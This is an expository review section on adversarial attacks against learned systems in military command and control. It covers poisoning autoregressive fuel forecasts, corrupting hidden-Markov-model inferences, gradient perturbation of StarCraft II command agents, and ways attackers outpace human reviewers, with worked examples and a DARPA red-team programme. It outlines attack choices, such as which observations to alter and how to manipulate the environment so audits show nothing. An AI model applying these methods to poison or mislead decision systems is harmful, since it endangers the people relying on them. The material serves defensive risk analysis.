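Command and control is how commanders gather information, make decisions, and pass orders to the people and machines under them. Learned components can sort incoming reports, forecast what units will need, or recommend orders. A military headquarters or a large company uses the same estimate in many decisions at once.

In their 2021 review of command and control, Caballero and colleagues point out that research on attacking learned systems usually considers a single algorithm. In a command structure, somebody has to notice attacks across many streams of information and limit their effects, often in several algorithms. People and machines with different capabilities also share control, so each may need a different kind of protection. They explore adversarial risk analysis as a way to handle these problems.

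When several people share control, each can forecast attacks carefully and still be wrong. Suppose three commanders, responsible for artillery, supplies and reserves, rely on the same estimate of an enemy's position. Each loses 6 if the estimate is false. The attacker gains what they lose, but uses resources worth 10 to corrupt the estimate. A commander who counts only her own loss expects no attack, because 6 is less than 10. But the attacker gains 18 from all three, so he attacks. A forecast therefore has to cover every decision that uses the estimate.

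Each commander may also rely on the others to pay for protection. Suppose each can pay 2 for an independent check that makes her own decision safe. If only one pays, the attacker still gains 12 by attacking, so he attacks and the other two lose 6 each. If two pay, his gain falls to 6, so he does not attack and the third commander is protected without paying. Each would therefore prefer that the other two pay. Someone with authority over all three can order two checks, preventing a combined loss of 18 at a cost of 4.

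### Poisoned forecasts

An autoregressive model predicts the next value in a series from earlier values. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, studied attackers who tamper with the data used for these forecasts, such as a trader who would profit if a market forecast moved in a certain direction. Ekin and Garega (2023), in *Command and control with poisoned temporal batch data*, consider the same kind of model in joint all-domain command and control, the US military's plan to link its forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. In their paper, an attacker with incomplete information alters a batch of data before it enters the forecasting method. Ekin and Garega find the forecasts vulnerable and discuss possible defences.

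A small calculation with invented figures shows how the damage arises. A depot's fuel demand was 10, 8 and 6.4 tonnes above normal in three successive weeks. The model predicts next week's excess as φ times this week's, and the usual least-squares estimate of φ is

(10 × 8 + 8 × 6.4) / (10² + 8²) = 0.8.

The forecast for the fourth week is 0.8 × 6.4, or 5.1 tonnes. If an attacker changes the last entry from 6.4 to 9.6, the estimate of φ rises to 0.956 and the forecast to 9.2. About 2.6 tonnes of the increase come from the false starting value and 1.5 from the false φ. A clerk who later corrects the entry without refitting the model will still forecast 6.1. The false φ also distorts longer plans, because it raises the forecast time for a surge in demand to fall by half from about three weeks to about fifteen. The depot might then order too much fuel, tie up trucks to carry it, and postpone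 an operation that appears to lack supplies.

The attacker need not touch the records at all. In the model of Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, he changes the thing that the forecaster measures. In outline, he minimises

Σ (forecast − his target)² + λ · Σ (size of his change)²,

summed over time, where λ sets how much he cares about effort. If he knows the models and they are linear, a standard method from control engineering gives his best attack. If he doesn't, he first estimates them from observation. An enemy who bought up local fuel to raise the depot's demand would be making an attack of this kind. Every entry in the records would be true, so auditing them would reveal nothing.

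*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) extends decision-based attacks to forecasting models that maintain a full probability distribution. Anand and Pappas (2026) use adversarial training to protect Spacetime, a neural forecasting model, against attackers who try to avoid detection. Their defence is designed for the worst case, so it leaves out the attacker's costs.

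### Corrupted estimates of a hidden state

Commanders often want to know something they cannot observe directly, such as whether an enemy unit is preparing to move. In a hidden Markov model, the unit switches between hidden states with known probabilities, and each state makes some observations more likely than others. The defender infers the state from the observations.

Suppose the unit is either resting or preparing, stays in its state from one day to the next with probability 0.8, and is equally likely to start in either. Its radio traffic is busy with probability 0.9 when it is preparing and 0.2 when it is resting. After two busy days, the probability that the unit is preparing is 91 percent. If an attacker makes the second day look quiet, the probability falls to 22 percent. If the attacker instead makes only the first day look quiet, it falls to 62 percent, because the later observation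 partly corrects the false one.

Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, set out the attacker's decision. He chooses which observations to replace in order to maximise the expected value of

w₁ · (benefit from the defender's false belief) − w₂ · (number of replacements),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much he values the deception and how much he fears discovery. He is unsure about the model's probabilities, which he describes with distributions of his own, and each replacement may fail. In the example, suppose that a replacement works 70 percent of the time, that w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 2, and that his benefit is the fall in the probability of "preparing". Altering the second day is then worth 2.8 to him. Altering both days would mislead the defender more, but it is worth only 2.3 because of the extra risk.

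Other attackers may want her to believe in a particular state, to make her beliefs as wrong as possible at a given time, or to make her infer a false history of the whole period. Finding the best attack is hard because even twenty daily reports, each with two possible values, allow more than a million versions of the batch. Caballero and colleagues therefore compare approximate methods, including the random walk that adversarial risk analysis uses elsewhere, and find that better attacks take more computing time. They also attack a model that labels words by part of speech. Throughout, the defender uses standard methods and does not suspect an attack, so the results show what an unprepared defender risks.

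An attacker who is uncertain about the model may be able to learn it. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives algorithms that reconstruct a model's probabilities and observations from the sequence of beliefs it produces. A headquarters that shares its estimates widely may therefore reveal the model that produced them. *Metaheuristics for White-box Path Attraction Attacks in Hidden Markov Models* (Koch, 2024) studies an attacker who already knows the model. It reports preliminary findings that some attacks severely degrade some models.

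Defences work best against errors whose timing nobody has chosen. *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) studies the Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity such as a position. The paper's method has meaningful guarantees when the corrupted moments are random and fewer than half of the total, even if an attacker coordinates the false values. The paper also proves strong impossibility results for the case where the attacker chooses the moments. Timing mattered in the radio example too, where the same change did far more damage on the second day than on the first.

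Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, protect a model that adds new hidden states as it runs. In the ordinary version, one extreme value can distort an existing state or create a spurious new one. They prove limits on the influence of contaminated data, including for a batch in which every observation is false. But they designed the method for outliers, and an attacker can still mislead the defender with ordinary values, such as a report of quiet radio traffic.

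### Misdirected command agents

A learned policy can also recommend or give the orders. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that command an armoured force in the video game StarCraft II, using maps that represent two US Army training scenarios. In one, the force has to cross a dry riverbed with only two crossing points and defeat the defenders, and in the other it has to defend a base. The agent receives a map image of 256 by 256 pixels and a list of 287 numbers, such as unit types and health. It orders each of five groups either to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map.

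The attacker intercepts the agent's observations and has complete access to its network, but he is not a player in the game, unlike the attacker in a threatened Markov decision process. At each step he treats the order that the agent currently prefers as the correct one. He then shifts every input by a fixed amount ε to make the agent less likely to choose that order, using a single-step version of the gradient attack from adversarial training.

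This attack takes little computation, but it only pushes the agent away from its preferred order, not towards one the attacker has chosen. In most cases that was enough. Over 100 games per setting, the agent's median reward fell steeply at ε of 0.05 or 0.08, and Dabholkar and colleagues judged 0.1 the best compromise between damage and secrecy. At that level in the riverbed scenario, the agent's force often headed for areas with no enemy. Its aircraft, which are crucial for winning, ended with 2 percent of their health on average, while the enemy's kept 77 percent. In the defensive scenario, the force retreated and mostly avoided battle, so its losses rose only slightly but the enemy survived.

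One agent withstood the attack even at larger values of ε, but it performed poorly as a commander, earning a much lower reward than its counterpart without an attack. To find out why it withstood the attack, the researchers stopped training a better algorithm early, at about the same level of reward, and that agent also withstood the attack. Both agents tended to give the same order whatever small changes the researchers made to the inputs. A tester who looked only at the drop in performance under attack could mistake this unresponsiveness for security.

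The enemy in these games followed a fixed script, and the paper reports no comparison with random noise of the same size. The results therefore show that the agents were fragile, but not how much of the damage required a clever attacker. It is also uncertain whether the attack would go unnoticed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about three times the usual limit in image tests. Dabholkar and colleagues show the altered maps at several levels but do not report testing whether human auditors noticed the changes.

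### What human confirmation can catch

Many organisations rely on a person to approve what a model recommends. How much this helps depends on whether the person can check the recommendation against an independent source. Suppose an attack makes the model err in 30 percent of cases. A reviewer with an independent source might catch 80 percent of those errors, leaving 6 percent of cases wrong, while a reviewer who sees only the same corrupted feed as the model might catch 20 percent, leaving 24 percent of cases wrong.

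These rates are illustrative, and none of the attack studies in this section measured the real ones. The closest measurement comes from Hu, He and colleagues, who found high acceptance of rumours even after a second language model had reviewed the same feed. That result supports the direction of the example but does not measure people's catch rate.

Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, this adds errors in 7 percent of cases. The independent reviewer still lowers the total error rate from 30 to 13 percent. The reviewer with the shared feed raises it to 31 percent, so the organisation would do better without this check if both kinds of error were equally harmful. On a quiet day, when the model errs in 2 percent of cases, even the independent reviewer would raise the total error rate to about 10 percent.

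An attacker will also adapt to the reviewer. He might switch to an attack that causes errors in only 20 percent of cases but makes them plausible enough that the reviewer catches just a tenth of them. Errors then remain in 18 percent of cases, three times what the defender expected with an independent reviewer. Or he could produce four times as many cases as the reviewer has time to examine. The reviewer would then catch 80 percent of the errors in a quarter of the cases, or 20 percent of all errors, and be no more useful than someone with the shared feed.

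The example of the approaching object depends on the same assumption. Waiting for a human lost at most 10, which makes sense only if the human has some other way to identify the object. Suppose she looks at the same image and radar data, so that the loss from waiting is the loss from fusion, plus 5 for the delay, minus a fifth of the extra damage from an attack. If both channels are attacked, the defender then loses 5 + 4 + 0.8 × 14 = 20.2. Waiting now has the highest worst-case loss of any option, and the minimax defender chooses fusion. If the attack's cost is uniformly distributed between 10 and 20, the probability of an attack on a defender who waits is 12 percent. The defender's expected loss is 10.3 from waiting and 9.6 from fusion, so the recommendation from adversarial risk analysis changes too.

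Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from the requirement that a person who approves lethal force must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information. Training can speed up quick judgements, she argues, but not careful reasoning, and a person who supervises many fast systems at once cannot follow each one. With slow systems, people who watch for hours while nothing happens stop paying attention. An attacker can exploit either weakness by choosing when to act.

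Devitt proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the documents patients use to state what treatment they want if they later cannot decide. Commanders would study a system in simulation and trials, then specify beforehand what it may do and when. This would give them time to think, and an attacker who corrupts the data while the system is in use could not influence what they had already decided. But the attacker may be able to fake the circumstances in which the directive permits an action. A directive that required evidence from an independent source before the most harmful actions would be harder to exploit.

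### From threats to a choice of defences

A defender with a limited budget has to choose between protecting a model, the network around it, and her finances if both fail. Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, divide a system into blocks arranged in levels. They then simulate a year of attacks many times over, as follows:

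1. Draw the number of attacks, and for each one the block where it enters.
2. Decide at random whether that block's defences stop it.
3. If they fail, decide whether the attack spreads to each connected block.
4. Add up the resulting losses.

When a block contains a learned model, the chance that its defences fail can be estimated from a security evaluation curve, which plots the model's accuracy against the strength of an attack. In one illustration, a network that reads handwritten digits is about 87 percent accurate at a given attack strength, and about 93 percent accurate with any of three defences. The estimated chance of failure is therefore 13 percent without a defence and 7 percent with one, with a distribution around each figure. If half of the successful attacks spread to the next block, a defence lowers the chance that an attack on the model reaches that block from 6.5 to 3.5 percent.

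This step assumes that every wrong prediction is a breach, but some wrong predictions in the stop-sign experiments of Wang, Luo and colleagues were not. A defender would do better to measure how often an attack changes the block's effect on the rest of the system.

The framework uses adversarial risk analysis to model deliberate attacks. The attacker sees the owner's defences, compares her system with other possible targets, and picks the one with the highest expected gain. Suppose he gains 10 if he succeeds and loses 2 if he fails. If his chance of success is 50 percent against her system and 40 percent against a rival's, he expects to gain 4 from attacking hers and 2.8 from attacking the rival's, so he chooses hers. If she cuts his chance to 20 percent, his expected gain from attacking her system falls to 0.4 and he moves to the rival. Camacho and colleagues hold the rivals' defences fixed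 because the owner knows little about them. If the rivals bought the same protection, her advantage would disappear and some of the attacks could return.

The worked example simplifies a real case in which a company rents out self-driving cars. Attacks can enter through the perception system or the location system and spread to the block that decides speed and direction. The threats include denial of service and malicious updates from a supplier, neither of which is aimed at this company specifically. A terrorist group or a criminal gang might also target the company by misleading its learned models, for example with altered traffic signs, and the terrorists could jam its satellite positioning. The company may lose money, equipment and hours of service.

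The company can buy a firewall, a module that protects the learned models, and a package that handles software patches and detects intruders. The law in the example requires insurance against equipment damage, and a better policy also covers downtime. The budget is €3,400. With only the required insurance, losses exceed €1.32 million in the worst 5 percent of simulated years. The table gives the best three of the 12 combinations within the budget.

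| Combination | Expected loss | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic insurance, model protection, patching and intruder detection | €22,835 | €2,300 | €25,135 |
| Better insurance, model protection, firewall | €43,919 | €2,950 | €46,869 |
| Basic insurance, model protection, firewall | €48,186 | €1,800 | €49,986 |

All three combinations protect the learned models, but they differ most in the ordinary security around those models. Replacing the firewall with patching and intruder detection costs €500 and reduces the expected loss by about €25,400. The best combination lowers the threshold that losses exceed in the worst 5 percent of years to €59,520.

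The budget may have ruled out a better option. The table implies that the better insurance costs €1,150 more than the basic policy. Adding it to the best combination would bring the cost to €3,450, €50 over the limit. A company that knew this would have good reason to question the limit.

The best combination stayed the same when Camacho and colleagues made the company up to 10,000 times more averse to risk. This check varied the company's preferences, but the size of the benefit depends mainly on the assumed attack rates and how well each defence works. They accept that the method is technical and requires intensive modelling, but expect that analysts could reuse templates for common blocks. Even a rough version of the analysis would make the company consider the whole system before spending its budget on the model alone.

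### Official tests on real equipment

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, is trying to find out how such attacks work in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, researchers have not demonstrated them in operational settings, and the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown. This lack of evidence fits the doubts raised in the RAND study about transferring laboratory attacks to military use, but it gives no reason to think that the systems are safe.

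SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team, a group that plays the attacker with the owner's permission, for ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with a series of exercises in battlefield settings. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said researchers know of individual weaknesses but have not fully explored how an enemy could combine them.

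DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a programme that addresses part of the problem of command structures. The programme covers attacks on the infrastructure around a model, such as tampering with the environment in which it runs, but it is limited to discriminative AI, such as classifiers, and excludes language models. A headquarters that used a language model to summarise reports would learn little from SABER about that part of its system.

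The defence company BAE Systems received a contract on 1 February 2026, according to an official notice reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) gives the contract's value as $3.9 million. These documents describe plans and contracts and contain no results from the exercises.

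Outside the military, criminals have defeated face checks in real use, and researchers have deceived cameras and lidar with physical objects. The attacks on forecasts, hidden Markov models and command agents described above were computer experiments, as was the choice of defences for the rental company. A field exercise could follow one false reading through the fused estimate, the recommendation and the reviewer to the final order, testing the links between them. It could also measure how many errors reviewers catch with and without an independent source.

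A red team attacks on orders, so it could not show how often a real enemy would attack. But it could record the hours and equipment each attack took, which would help the defender narrow her range for the attacker's costs. In the small example, a narrower range was enough to change her decision.
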